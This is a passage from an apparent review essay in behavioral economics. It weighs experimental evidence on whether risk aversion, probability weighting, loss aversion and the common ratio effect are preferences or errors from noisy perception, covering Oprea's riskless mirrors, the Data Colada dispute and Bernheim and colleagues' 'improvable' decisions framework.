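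Some defenders of optimal models answer that the critics have singled out a few papers, and leading Bayesian theorists say they never aimed to prove people optimal. Others argue that optimality is a natural starting assumption, because natural selection favours animals that perceive and act well. That is a reason to expect good perception where it mattered for survival, but shortcuts would also have helped animals survive. The psychologist Talis Bachmann, in a commentary published with the review, agrees with testing more specific models but doubts that a general one is possible, because people differ so much in their biology and expectations. If he is right, theorists will need to give each person her own prior, which leaves them even more freedom to explain her errors as optimal.

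The bare claim that people are optimal can fairly be called trivial, but more specific claims can turn out to be wrong. One popular theory says that faint moving objects look slow because people expect most things to be still or to move slowly. Later experiments found that fast objects can look even faster when they are faint, which the theory does not predict. Expectations also fail to explain why the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier, since people expect small things to be light.

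Rahnev and Denison advise dropping the question of optimality, which suits a psychologist who only wants to predict behaviour. An economist who wants to know whether people choose badly still has to ask it, but she can measure their limits separately from the choices she wants to judge. Khaw and colleagues partly did this by measuring how often students contradicted themselves, which is evidence of noise that doesn't depend on how cautious the students were. But the experiment had no separate measure of what sums the students expected.

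## Whether imprecise perception explains the known anomalies

Khaw and colleagues found that students who chose more randomly also seemed more cautious, as their theory of cognitive noise predicts. But the researchers estimated both the noise and the caution from the same choices. A more convincing test would measure a person's imprecision in a task that doesn't involve risk, or change the imprecision and see whether her choices change too.

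Oprea and Woodford (2026), in *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise*, present imprecise perception as a unified explanation of many of the most important anomalies, which are regular patterns of choice that expected utility theory does not predict. They argue that the brain has to represent information imprecisely and corrects for this in a broadly Bayesian way, so the resulting biases may be the best response to the imprecision. They also expect the biases to vary with seemingly irrelevant details of a choice.

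The rival explanation is that the anomalies reflect people's tastes. Some people may, for example, dislike losses more than they like gains, or enjoy having a small chance of a big prize. But stable tastes should not depend on whether a sum of money is shown as a numeral or as scattered coins.

### Number sense and caution

Barretto-García and colleagues (2023), in *Individual risk attitudes arise from noise in neurocognitive magnitude representations*, tested 64 people. In a brain scanner, participants judged which of two clouds of coins contained more. Outside the scanner, they chose repeatedly between a guaranteed sum and a 55% chance of a larger one. Half of these trials showed the sums as numerals and half as clouds of coins.

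A gamble like this is fair when the prize is 1.82 times the certain sum. People wanted a prize of about 2.24 times the certain sum when they saw numerals and 2.46 times when they saw coins, so they were more cautious when the sums were harder to read. People who were better at comparing clouds of coins in the scanner also tended to be less cautious with money, with a correlation of 0.35 for bets shown as coins and 0.28 for bets shown as numerals.

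A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the differences in caution between people. The true link may be stronger, since measurement errors would weaken the correlation. But people who are good at comparing quantities may also be better at arithmetic, and so more likely to work out a gamble's average payoff. The comparison between coins and numerals is better evidence, because the same people saw both.

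The brain scans support the theory less clearly. Barretto-García and colleagues estimated how precisely each person's parietal cortex, an area that responds to number, represented the coins. People with more precise representations tended to be less cautious when the bets appeared as coins (a correlation of 0.26). For numerals the correlation was only 0.09, which could easily be due to chance.

De Hollander, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference*, varied the amount of noise within each person by showing 30 people the two options one after the other. People had to remember the first option while they looked at the second. Memory adds noise, so regression bias should be stronger for the first option. When the gamble comes first, people should remember a prize that is small for the experiment as larger than it was, which should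 make them more willing to gamble. They should remember a large prize as smaller and be less willing.

The results fit this prediction. When the gamble came first, people treated its 55% chance of winning as if it were 58% at the lowest stakes and 37% at the highest. The 58% is too uncertain to show that people sought risk, but the order of the options made a clear difference at every stake size. A version of the experiment that used numerals, with 58 participants, had the same main results. Diminishing marginal utility might explain why people grew more cautious as the stakes rose, but it can't explain why the order mattered.

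On trials when a person's parietal cortex represented the first sum less precisely, she also chose less consistently and moved further from the choices that would earn the most on average. The second effect was small. People acted as if the chance of winning were 18.5 percentage points away from the true 55% on the noisier trials, compared with 16.7 points on the clearer ones. The scans measured precision only roughly, so the true effect may be larger, but most of the bias was present on the clearer trials too.

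In de Hollander and colleagues' model, some people like risk because they expect gambles to have large prizes. As in Khaw and colleagues' work, these expectations are inferred from the same choices they are meant to explain. One way to avoid this circularity is to control what people have reason to expect. Frydman and Jin (2022) did this by varying the range of possible payoffs, and found that choices responded more strongly to differences in payoffs when the range was narrow. This makes sense if the brain has limited precision and spreads it over the range it has to cover.

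### Small and large probabilities

Caution is only part of what an economist has to explain. The same people often pay too much for long shots, and they become bold when they face a likely loss. Tversky and Kahneman called this the fourfold pattern:

| | 10% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Of winning $25 | Worth $2.50 on average, but people value it more highly | Worth $22.50 on average, but people value it less highly |
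| Of losing $25 | Costs $2.50 on average, but people would pay more to avoid it | Costs $22.50 on average, but people would pay less to avoid it |

In all four cases people act as if small chances were larger than they are and large chances smaller. Prospect theory describes this with a probability weighting function, a curve that shows how much weight people give to each stated probability.

Enke and Graeber (2023) studied this pattern in *Cognitive Uncertainty* by asking people how much they trusted their own answers. After saying what a bet was worth to her, a participant gave the percentage chance that its true value to her lay within a one-dollar window around her answer. The remaining percentage is her cognitive uncertainty. More than 3,000 people took part in the online experiments, which also covered judgements from evidence and forecasts of variables such as inflation.

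People had some doubt about more than 80% of their valuations. The more doubt they had, the less their valuations changed with the stated probability. When people had no doubt, their median valuation showed essentially no probability weighting.

A person who is unsure of her answer may move it towards a middle value, much as the lamp buyer moved her estimates towards €20. If she moves it 30% of the way towards 50%, she will treat a 10% chance as 22% and a 90% chance as 78%. If she moves it 60% of the way, she will treat them as 34% and 66%.

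Enke and Graeber found the same flattening when people judged probabilities from evidence, and the more doubtful people made less use of base rates. A taste for long shots can't explain a mistake about base rates, so this is a good reason to look for a common cause. But doubt and flattening could occur together for some other reason, so Enke and Graeber made some problems harder, for example by writing the probabilities as algebraic expressions or turning a bet into a sequence of bets. Doubt increased and the answers became flatter.

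The harder problems are good evidence that some probability weighting is a response to difficulty, because a person should not enjoy a 10% chance more when she has to calculate that it is 10%. These problems do not show how much of the weighting in easy problems has the same cause. People who had no doubts about their answers hardly weighted probabilities at all, which suggests that most of it does. However, some of them may have decided to calculate each bet's average payoff, and someone who follows that rule will feel sure of her answer whatever her tastes are.

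A pull towards 50% also can't be the whole explanation, because people know that an impossible event is impossible and a certain one is certain. The weighting curve therefore has to return to the truth at both ends. Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, show how a Bayesian could produce such a curve. In their model, the mind represents a probability $p$ by a noisy signal,

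$$m=F(p)+\varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The steeper $F$ is, the more easily a person can tell neighbouring probabilities apart. Her precision is

$$J(p)=\frac{F'(p)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Away from the ends, and if she expects all probabilities equally often, her best estimate has an average bias of roughly

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left(\frac1{J(p)}\right).$$

Suppose that $F$ is the logarithm of the odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Its slope is $1/[p(1-p)]$, so precision is highest near 0 and 1, and the bias is

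$$2\sigma^2\,p(1-p)(1-2p).$$

This bias is positive below one half, negative above it, and zero at 0, ½ and 1. With $\sigma=0.5$, she will on average estimate a 10% chance as about 14%, a 25% chance as 30% and a 90% chance as 86%. This happens because she perceives probabilities further from zero less precisely, so an impression of 10% is more likely to come from a true value well above 10% than from one well below it.

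Tong and colleagues tested the model on existing data from 86 people who had judged what percentage of the dots in a display were a certain colour. When they let the data determine how precision varied, the best-fitting precision was highest near 0% and 100%, and a model with equal precision everywhere fitted worse. They found the same pattern in data on how people price lotteries and choose between bets. In a new experiment, they showed people displays in which the percentages clustered around two values. The expectations that best explained people's answers shifted to match those clusters, while the pattern of precision stayed the same.

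The bias in the dot experiments must come from misperception, because no one has a preference for seeing more black dots than there are. The cause is less certain for bets, because the experimenter usually states the probability outright. The similarity between the curves for dots and bets makes a common origin plausible, but a preference could also happen to produce a curve of the same shape.

### Bets with the risk taken out

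If a taste for risk causes the fourfold pattern, the pattern should disappear when there is no risk. Oprea (2024) tested this in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* by asking people to value sets of 100 boxes. Suppose 90 of the boxes contain $25 each and ten are empty. In the lottery version, the experimenter opens one box at random and pays out what is inside. In what Oprea calls the mirror version, the experimenter adds up the money in all the boxes and divides by 100, so the set pays $22.50 for certain. Anyone who values the mirror at less than $22.50 has made a mistake, however much she dislikes risk.

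The main experiment had 184 online participants. Each valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors; some valued the lotteries first and others the mirrors. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

Oprea also tested for loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains. He asked how large a gain people would need before they accepted an even chance of that gain or a loss of $10. In the mirror version, a gain of $14 and a loss of $10 produce a guaranteed profit of $2. People should accept the mirror whenever the gain is above $10, but on average they required a larger gain than that. This apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong as in the lotteries.

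People who showed these patterns strongly in lotteries usually did so in mirrors too, with a correlation of 0.62. If the patterns came purely from a taste for risk, people would show them in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% of participants did. The patterns were also stronger in people who decided quickly, contradicted themselves or doubted their own answers.

Oprea attributes the mistakes to complexity, by which he means the effort or difficulty of working out what something is worth. Arithmetic does not seem to be the obstacle, since the results hardly changed when he gave 90 other people four boxes instead of 100. He thinks many people make a rough guess to avoid the effort of setting up the problem. Noisy perception corrected towards what is usual can produce such a guess, but Oprea also allows for inattention and other shortcuts.

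Oprea then tested 113 students, who had more training and five times the stakes. The fourfold pattern became weaker in both versions and was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Loss aversion was only 54% as strong in mirrors. So for more careful people, the mistakes found in mirrors explain much of the fourfold pattern but perhaps only half of loss aversion. This division is uncertain, because risk may itself make a problem harder to think about. If it does, some of the difference between lotteries and mirrors could also be error.

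### Were the participants confused?

On the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn presented an objection he had developed with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu. Before the valuations, participants had answered questions about how the lotteries and mirrors paid out, and 75% had made at least one mistake. Among the other 25%, the median valuations of mirrors were correct, while those of lotteries followed prospect theory.

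Participants had also contradicted themselves unusually often. In Oprea's data, 21% of people gave answers such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more highly than a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Simonsohn concluded that some participants had mistaken the mirrors for lotteries and that others had answered more or less at random.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to teach people the rules. Participants had to correct each mistake before continuing, and the error rate on the questions about mirrors fell by more than half from the first to the last. He also pointed out that the patterns survive among people who made no mistakes on the questions if we use mean instead of median valuations. When these people valued mirrors wrongly, about three quarters of their errors were in the direction that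 prospect theory predicts, and their errors in valuing mirrors still predicted their errors in valuing lotteries.

Random answers could produce much of the fourfold pattern. On a scale from $0 to $25, most possible answers are above $2.50, the expected value of a 10% chance of $25, so someone who answers at random will usually overvalue that chance. She will usually undervalue a 90% chance of $25, because most answers are below its expected value of $22.50. Across the eight tasks that measure the pattern, random answers would err in the direction prospect theory predicts more than 80% of the time. Oprea's figure of three quarters therefore does not show that people were doing anything more systematic than guessing.

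It also matters whether we use the mean or the median. Suppose one person in five answers at random, averaging $12.50, while everyone else correctly values the mirror of a 10% chance at $2.50. The mean is then $4.50, which looks like strong probability weighting, although the median is still $2.50. But in the Bayesian noise models, a typical person's estimate is biased. Those models therefore have a problem if the people who understood the task best really valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. In the full sample, however, even the median valuations of mirrors showed the pattern.

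In *Reply to Data Colada 124*, Oprea says he designed the mirrors to detect careless answers of this kind. If people also answer carelessly when they value lotteries, economists are wrong to read those valuations as tastes. This is a fair defence of his general conclusion. But Simonsohn reasonably replies that if Oprea's participants were much more confused than those in earlier studies, we can't use his results to work out how much of the earlier evidence was due to confusion.

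A simple choice between two options avoids part of the problem, because random answers then push the results towards an even split. Wu ran such an experiment and found that people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. However, only about half of them chose a 10% chance of winning over its average value, whereas prospect theory predicts that most people would. Oprea cites an earlier experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly identical simple choices over mirrors and lotteries. Because the two results conflict, it is still unclear how much of the pattern remains when people understand the task and only have to choose.

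Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, objects to a different part of Oprea's argument. He accepts that the patterns can appear without risk but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based the theory on general principles of perception and wrote in 1979 that such departures from expected utility must have "normatively unacceptable consequences". If Wakker is right, complexity helps explain prospect theory rather than replacing it.

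Oprea agrees in his replies that prospect theory describes real patterns, and says he supports one of two long-standing interpretations of it. This removes much of the disagreement. An economist can use prospect theory's equations to predict what people will pay for a lottery ticket without assuming that the equations describe what people want.

### The common ratio effect

In another anomaly, people switch to the riskier of two options when the chances of winning in both fall by the same factor. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1979 that 80% of people preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the researchers divided both probabilities by four, only 35% preferred a 25% chance of 3,000 to a 20% chance of 4,000. Expected utility theory does not allow this switch, because dividing both probabilities by four divides both expected utilities by four and leaves their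 order unchanged.

Random slips explain only part of the change. Suppose that everyone slightly prefers the certain 3,000, and that late noise, which enters after people have valued the options, makes 20% of them choose the other option. The difference in expected utility is a quarter as large in the second problem, so people should slip more often. Under the logit formula, the share choosing the safer option would fall from 80% to

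$$\frac{4^{1/4}}{4^{1/4}+1}\approx59\%.$$

It actually fell well below half, which slips around a single shared preference can't produce.

Early noise, which affects the probabilities before a person combines them with the prizes, can explain these choices better. Suppose a person moves each uncertain probability 40% of the way towards 50%, so that she treats 80% as 68%, 25% as 35% and 20% as 32%. In the first problem, she values the gamble at 0.68 × 4,000 = 2,720 and takes the certain 3,000. In the second, she values the riskier option at 0.32 × 4,000 = 1,280 and the safer one at only 0.35 × 3,000 = 1,050, so she takes the riskier one.

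But this works only because she treats 100% as exactly 100%. If she also moved it towards the middle, to 80%, the sure prize would seem to be worth only 2,400 and she would gamble both times. It is reasonable to assume that people recognise a certain prize, but someone who does could also be using a simpler rule, such as taking whatever is certain.

In *Noise and Bias*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani (2025) combine noise with rules like this. In their model, people sometimes assess the value of each option imprecisely and try to choose the highest, and sometimes use a shortcut that requires less calculation. They tested the model in two experiments, one on judgements of probability and the other on people's attraction to certainty in lotteries. They found that neither noise nor shortcuts alone could explain the results, but a model with both could.

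In 2024, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argued that common ratio effects reflect true preferences. If they are right, late noise does not explain these effects. Their argument may not rule out early noise or a shortcut, because either can change the option a person usually chooses, just as a taste would.

### Losses, wording and complicated options

The noise theory explains caution over small gambles and the weighting of probabilities better than it explains loss aversion. Suppose someone has an even chance of winning one sum or losing another, perceives both sums with the same noise and expects both to come from the same range. In Khaw and colleagues' model, she corrects her impressions of both in the same way. Because the chances are equal, she should accept whenever the gain seems larger than the loss. When the two sums are equal, this happens half the time, so she shows no loss aversion.

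The model makes Mosteller and Nogee's subject cautious if he thinks of the bet as paying 5 cents for an even chance of 10.7 cents, but not if he thinks of it as an even chance of winning 5.7 cents or losing 5. To produce loss aversion, a theorist has to add an assumption, such as different expectations about gains and losses. Oprea notes that Woodford derived loss aversion from noise in 2012, but only under some assumptions. The students' loss aversion was about half as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, so a real dislike of losses may also contribute.

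The theory partly explains why wording affects people's choices. In the disease problem, one group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving 600. With $\beta = 0.91$, the value that fits Mosteller and Nogee's subject, 600 seems only 2.72 times as large as 200, so the gamble seems to save about 9% fewer lives than the certain programme. The other group chose between 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600. With the same $\beta$, 600 seems only 1.45 times as large as 400, so the gamble seems to cause about 4% fewer deaths. Noise thus leads people to prefer the certain programme when the outcomes are described as lives saved and the gamble when they are described as deaths, as Tversky and Kahneman found.

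But it predicts a stronger effect for lives saved, whereas the effect they found was slightly stronger for deaths. Noise in the probabilities could correct this by pulling both one third and two thirds towards one half. It still would not explain why people didn't subtract 400 from 600 and see that the two versions were the same, because the theory mostly describes how people use the numbers they are given.

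People's attitude to their own doubt may matter too. In three large experiments, on belief updating, visual perception and bets with several stages, de Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues found that most people undervalue options they find complex. They could not explain this by risk aversion, mistaken beliefs or inattention. Regression bias should make people undervalue complex options that are worth more than usual and overvalue those worth less. Consistently undervaluing them looks more like a dislike of being unsure, which is a preference, though it would affect only people whose thinking is imprecise.

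Some inconsistency may even be deliberate. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) offered people the same pairs of lotteries repeatedly, and many kept changing their choice. The changes were related to conflicts between prominent features of the lotteries, such as the probabilities of their extreme outcomes. Task difficulty and demands on attention didn't explain them. If people sometimes change their choices on purpose, economists can't treat all inconsistency as noise, the way Khaw and colleagues did when they compared students. This problem affects Barretto-García and colleagues' coin task less, because people have no reason to vary their answers about which cloud contains more coins.

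## Whether a mistake can be told from a preference

Someone who changes her choice on purpose and someone who changes it by accident can leave exactly the same record. The problem also arises with a single choice. Suppose a woman takes €4 for certain instead of an even chance of €10. Here are two explanations:

- She dislikes risk and sees the options exactly. Her utility is the square root of what she wins, so the €4 is worth √4 = 2 to her and the bet only ½√10, or about 1.58.
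- She wants as much money as possible on average, but the €10 seems like €7.50 to her. The bet therefore seems to be worth €3.75.

She chose correctly if the first explanation is true, but if the second is true, she gave up €1 on average by mistake. Economists call this an identification problem, because the same choice fits many combinations of preference and error.

### Every goal fits every choice

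Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their argument applies to any observer. They describe a person as a goal $R$ and a planner $p$, which is a rule that turns goals into behaviour. A pair fits the observed behaviour $\pi$ if

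$$p(R)=\pi.$$

Any goal fits the person's behavior if we pair it with the right planner, such as one that ignores the goal and always produces $\pi$. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

Some of the pairs that fit are absurd. The woman who took the €4 might want nothing and act from habit, or she might always pick the option she likes least. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation would not rule these out, because they are among the simplest available. A short computer program can construct them from the behaviour, while a realistic account of someone's aims and biases is much longer. The lengths depend on the programming language, so this part of their argument is less rigorous than the first. They conclude that an observer has to assume something about what people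 want or how they go wrong. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

*Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) points out that economists need such assumptions even if they take everyone to be fully rational. Someone who always picks cake over a painful early death could, in theory, be happiest when death is her only option. Her choices can't rule this out, so economists have to rely on common sense to reject it.

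Kőszegi and Rabin also show that a safe assumption can reveal a mistake. They imagine a woman who bets on a fair coin after seeing how it landed on earlier flips:

| Earlier flips | The bet she takes | The bet she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| None | $120 on heads, $90 on tails | $85 on heads, $120 on tails |
| Three heads | $85 on heads, $120 on tails | $120 on heads, $90 on tails |
| Three tails | $120 on heads, $85 on tails | $90 on heads, $120 on tails |

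After three heads she takes a bet that is worth $2.50 less on average. Assume that she values every dollar equally, however the coin lands. If $h$ is the probability she gives to heads, her choice implies

$$85h+120(1-h)>120h+90(1-h),$$

so $h$ is less than 6/13, or about 46%. She thinks that tails is due, which is known as the gambler's fallacy.

Once we know this, we can learn about her tastes from choices that would otherwise make no sense. Suppose that after three heads, she prefers a bet that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Her preferred bet pays one fewer piece of fruit either way, but she expects tails, so we can conclude that she likes oranges better than apples.

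Someone could defend a gambler's rationality by saying that she simply enjoys betting on tails after three heads. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that this explanation fits her choices as well as the gambler's fallacy does. They object that the defender has to invent it after seeing what she did, whereas someone who knows about the fallacy could have predicted her choices.

That answer seems sufficient for coins. Oprea's riskless "mirrors" of lotteries rely on an equally safe assumption, that people prefer more money to less. Economists can't make a comparable assumption about the woman who took €4 over an even chance of €10, because whether she chose well depends on how much she dislikes risk, which is what they are trying to find out.

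### Why "improvable" and not "mistaken"

In March 2026 a team of four economists published a framework for this problem and tested three ways of solving it. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, start from a person who has a set of options $A$. Each option $a$ leads to various consequences with various probabilities, which we can write as $F_a$, and $u$ measures how well these serve her aims. Her best choice solves

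$$\max_{a\in A}\,u(F_a).$$

She can fail in three ways. In a failure of characterisation, she overlooks an option or misunderstands what it would lead to, so she has the wrong $A$ or the wrong $F_a$. In a failure of judgment, she evaluates the consequences by a measure other than her own $u$. In a failure of optimisation, she understands the options and knows her aims but does not find or choose the best option.

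Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove a failure of judgment. Suppose a critic says that people who consume a lot of sugary drinks give too little weight to their health. The critic could show that they don't know the risks, or don't think about them, but these are failures of characterisation rather than judgment. If someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, no further fact will prove her wrong.

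Failures of optimisation are real but hard to detect. In one example, someone who dislikes risk finds it tiring to work out how much a particular risk should bother her, so she takes whichever bet pays more on average. Her choices look like those of an ideal agent who doesn't mind risk, although they don't serve her own aims.

They call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and a perfect ability to optimise would choose differently. They avoid the word "mistake" because the person may have used a shortcut that saved enough effort to be worth using. The choice is still improvable, because a planner who thinks faster, or who can work out the answer once for thousands of people, could do better.

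This differs from all three of the standards used so far:

| Choice | Full-information standard | Given-perception standard | Given-capacity standard | Improvable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a fair price for a used car that turns out to have a hidden fault | Error | No error | No error | No |
| Taking the dearer coffee after a sensible glance at both labels | Error | No error | No error | Yes |
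| Taking the dearer coffee after the same glance, when buying fifty packs | Error | No error | Error | Yes |

The planner does not know about the fault in the car, so she would have bought it too. But she can read the coffee labels and divide. The definition therefore counts a choice as a mistake if it results from limits on perception or thought, but not if it results from missing information.

The definition is harder to apply to the woman who judges second-hand lamps by eye. A planner who has only the woman's blurred impression of a lamp can do no better than the woman, but a planner who can look at the lamp with perfect eyesight can do much better. The definition is therefore clear only when we know what counts as the person's information.

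### Bags of tickets

Bernheim and colleagues ran seven experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In the main one, 999 people recruited online each made 20 choices between two bags of coloured tickets. If a choice counted for payment, the experimenters drew one ticket from the chosen bag and paid what it was worth.

In a typical risky task, every ticket in one bag paid $25, while 80% of the tickets in the other paid $30 and the rest paid nothing. The second bag was worth $24 on average. The chance of winning $30 varied from 10% to 90%, and the certain sum was a dollar above the bet's average value half the time and a dollar below it the other half. Someone who cared only about the average would therefore take the certain sum half the time. To look for the common ratio effect, the experimenters also divided both chances by five, so that people chose between a 20% chance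 of $25 and a 16% chance of $30.

The risk-free tasks looked similar, but all the tickets in a bag paid the same amount, so the draw made no difference. People might choose between a bag that paid $25 and one whose payment was written as a calculation, such as 0.8 × 30. Since that comes to $24, anyone who picked the second bag made an improvable choice.

People also rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100, and filled in a table for each bag with the chance of drawing each colour and what it paid. Two thirds filled in the tables before each choice, and the rest only after making all their choices.

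### Three methods that disagree

Economists most often look for improvable choices by testing whether people understood their options. People who filled in the tables first chose the certain sum 74% of the time, showing strong small-stakes risk aversion. They also showed the common ratio effect, taking the safer option 15 percentage points less often when both chances were a fifth as large. Only 11% of their tables for the risky tasks contained an error.

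A second method is to discount choices that people themselves doubt. The third is to look for the same pattern in tasks where it has to be an error, as Oprea did with his mirrors. For these two methods, Bernheim and colleagues used the people who filled in the tables last, because filling them in earlier might have affected their confidence and choices.

| Choices | Safe option chosen | Common ratio effect |
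|---|---|---|
| Risky, with correct tables | 75% | 15 points |
| Risky, with errors in the tables | 67% | 8 points |
| Risky, with confidence of 50 or more | 78% | 19 points |
| Risky, with confidence below 50 | 43% | −15 points |
| Risk-free, tables filled in last | 64% | 14 points |

If misunderstanding caused the two anomalies, they should be weaker among people who understood the task, but they were stronger. The confidence ratings are even stronger evidence against the idea that caution is a mistake. People were surest of their cautious choices, so by this method the bold choices are the ones to disregard. By the third method, which used risk-free tasks, both anomalies are errors. People favoured the plain sum of money even when the alternative was another fixed sum, and they did so less when both payments required a calculation.

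At most one of these verdicts on caution can be right, so Bernheim and colleagues went on to test the methods themselves.

Many mistakes don't show up in the tables. In the risk-free tasks, people who filled in a table before choosing still made the wrong choice 11% of the time, and in about a quarter of those cases they had written down both payments correctly and then picked the smaller one. They tended to pick the payment that needed no calculation, so some may not have trusted their own arithmetic.

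The tables probably miss even more in the risky tasks, since a person can know every chance and prize and still be unable to weigh them. In 6% of the cases where someone faced both versions of a bet, she turned down the larger certain sum and accepted the smaller. The tables were correct in three quarters of these reversals. Some of these people may have been close to indifferent, but it would be hard to rely on their choices as evidence of what they want.

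### What people mean by doubt

A person who reports low confidence may think she chose badly, or may only doubt that the bet will pay off. Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 new people to explain their doubts about three risky and three risk-free choices, and gave them eight possible reasons. Four of these imply that the person thinks she could have chosen better, for example because she didn't understand the options or used an unreliable shortcut. The other four do not imply this. For example, she may be nearly indifferent between the options, or may have picked something whose outcome nobody can know in advance.

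For the risky choices, people gave their highest rating to one of the first four reasons only 22% of the time, and to one of the other four 87% of the time. (Ties make the total exceed 100%.) The reason rated highest most often, in half of the cases, was that they couldn't know what they would get. For the risk-free choices, one of the first four reasons got the highest rating 52% of the time, so people were willing to admit to possible errors when the task gave them grounds to.

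Enke and Graeber ask a more precise question about confidence, which is how certain a person is that she made her best decision, given her preferences and the available information. Bernheim and colleagues put this question to 349 people, who had to pass a check that they understood it. The first four reasons now came top for 38% of risky choices, but not knowing what they would get still came top for 45%.

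Enke and Graeber saw the paper before it circulated and replied in February 2026 with *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*. They argue that the most common reason people give for being unsure is ambiguous. Someone who says she is unsure because she can't know what she'll get may be talking about the payout. But she may also mean that the risk makes it hard to decide which option is better for her, in which case she has understood the question correctly.

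Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people, who made 1,030 choices. Not knowing the payout was again the top reason in about half of the doubtful cases. In 303 of these, Enke and Graeber asked what the person had meant. In 74% of them, she said that not knowing the payout made her unsure which lottery she preferred, not just that she didn't know how much she would get. In a reworded version with 100 people, the figure was 80%.

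They also looked at existing data in which people faced the same choice between a bet and a certain sum five times in a row. Across 948 such choices, people contradicted themselves more often when the bet's payoffs were more spread out, with a correlation of 0.53. This supports the idea that risk makes choices harder as well as their results less certain.

The 74% is good evidence about what people meant, because careless answers would have pulled the figure towards 50%. But people had only two answers to choose from and may have picked the one that sounded more thoughtful. Enke and Graeber also object that the original list left out the most natural reason for doubt, the difficulty of working out which option one prefers. The objection is fair, because a person with this difficulty could easily have settled for the reason about not knowing what she would get.

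But the reply doesn't make low confidence a valid test for mistakes, and Enke and Graeber don't claim that it does. Both teams agree that being unsure about a choice doesn't necessarily mean the choice is bad. Enke and Graeber say that nobody proposed low confidence as a general test, and that psychologists have long known of tasks in which people do well but feel unsure. They admit that their own earlier work was sometimes imprecise about this. When they and Oprea concluded in 2025 that a common form of impatience about money is a mistake, they relied on three other kinds of evidence as well as people's doubts.

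Researchers still disagree about how doubtful people respond. In Enke and Graeber's 2023 study, people with more doubt responded less to changes in the probabilities. Bernheim and colleagues compared people's responses to a $2 change in the certain sum. Doubtful people again responded less in the risk-free tasks. They responded more in the risky tasks, though the correlations were weak.

Both results could be right. A person who is nearly indifferent between a bet and a certain sum has good reason to feel unsure, and an extra $2 may be enough to change her mind. Someone who strongly prefers certainty will feel sure of her choice and won't change it for $2. This may also partly explain why the most confident people were the most cautious.

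### When people notice that there is no risk

The third method relies on people making the same error in both kinds of task. Bernheim and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the matching patterns, that some people mistook the risk-free tasks for risky ones. If so, these people applied their ordinary attitude to risk where there was no risk. Their risk-free choices would be wrong, but we couldn't infer from them whether the same attitude is a mistake when the risk is real.

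The tables support this explanation. People who filled them in first wrote, in 12% of the risk-free tasks, that tickets in the same bag paid different amounts. In those tasks they took the "safe" option 71% of the time and showed a common ratio effect of 23 points, compared with 53% and 4 points in the other risk-free tasks.

The researchers then tried to make the absence of risk more obvious. In one experiment, a red box on the screen reminded people that the task did not involve any risk. In another, with 1,200 people, they used displays like Oprea's. The table shows how often people chose the safe option, with the common ratio effect in points in brackets:

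| Version | Risky tasks | Risk-free tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tables filled in after all the choices | 76% (17) | 64% (14) |
| Tables filled in before each choice | 74% (15) | 55% (6) |
| Reminder that there is no risk | 77% (14) | 56% (8) |
| Oprea's displays | 78% (14) | 60% (4) |
| Oprea's displays with a reminder | 76% (10) | 53% (2) |

The figures for the Oprea-style displays use only the kind of task each person did first. Among people who answered every comprehension question correctly, both patterns disappeared in the risk-free tasks (49% and 0 points) but remained strong in the risky ones (81% and 16 points). Simonsohn and his co-authors had found much the same in Oprea's own data.

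Oprea argued that people who fail such questions are just inattentive and take the same shortcuts in both kinds of task. If so, the people who answered correctly should have been less cautious in the risky tasks too, but in these experiments they were slightly more cautious.

Bad arithmetic was not to blame either. When people worked out the payments in the risk-free tasks, they were usually right, and their errors did not favour either option. A few calculated correctly but still chose the smaller payment. This happened more often when the larger payment was the one that needed calculating. Bernheim and colleagues take this as a sign that people dislike relying on their own sums. That dislike would be a mistake in a risk-free task, but it wouldn't show that people are wrong to dislike real risk.

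Matching patterns in risky and risk-free tasks are weak evidence that caution is a mistake, but it doesn't follow that caution is a preference. In the experiment with the red box, 82% of people said they had done calculations in the risk-free tasks, but only 48% said so of the risky ones. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that people think about the two kinds of task differently. A supporter of the noise theory could agree, and add that this is why the patterns differ, since the theory predicts regression bias only when people don't calculate. A formula on the screen encourages people to calculate, which may remove the imprecision that the risk-free task was supposed to detect. Bernheim and colleagues recognise this danger in general, and note that nobody has a good rule for designing tasks that avoid it.

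People who didn't calculate in the risk-free tasks would be a better test, but there were few of them. In the experiment with the red box, 22 people said that calculation would have helped but was too much effort, and they showed both patterns clearly. In the larger experiment, 58 people said the same. They made many errors but showed hardly any pattern.

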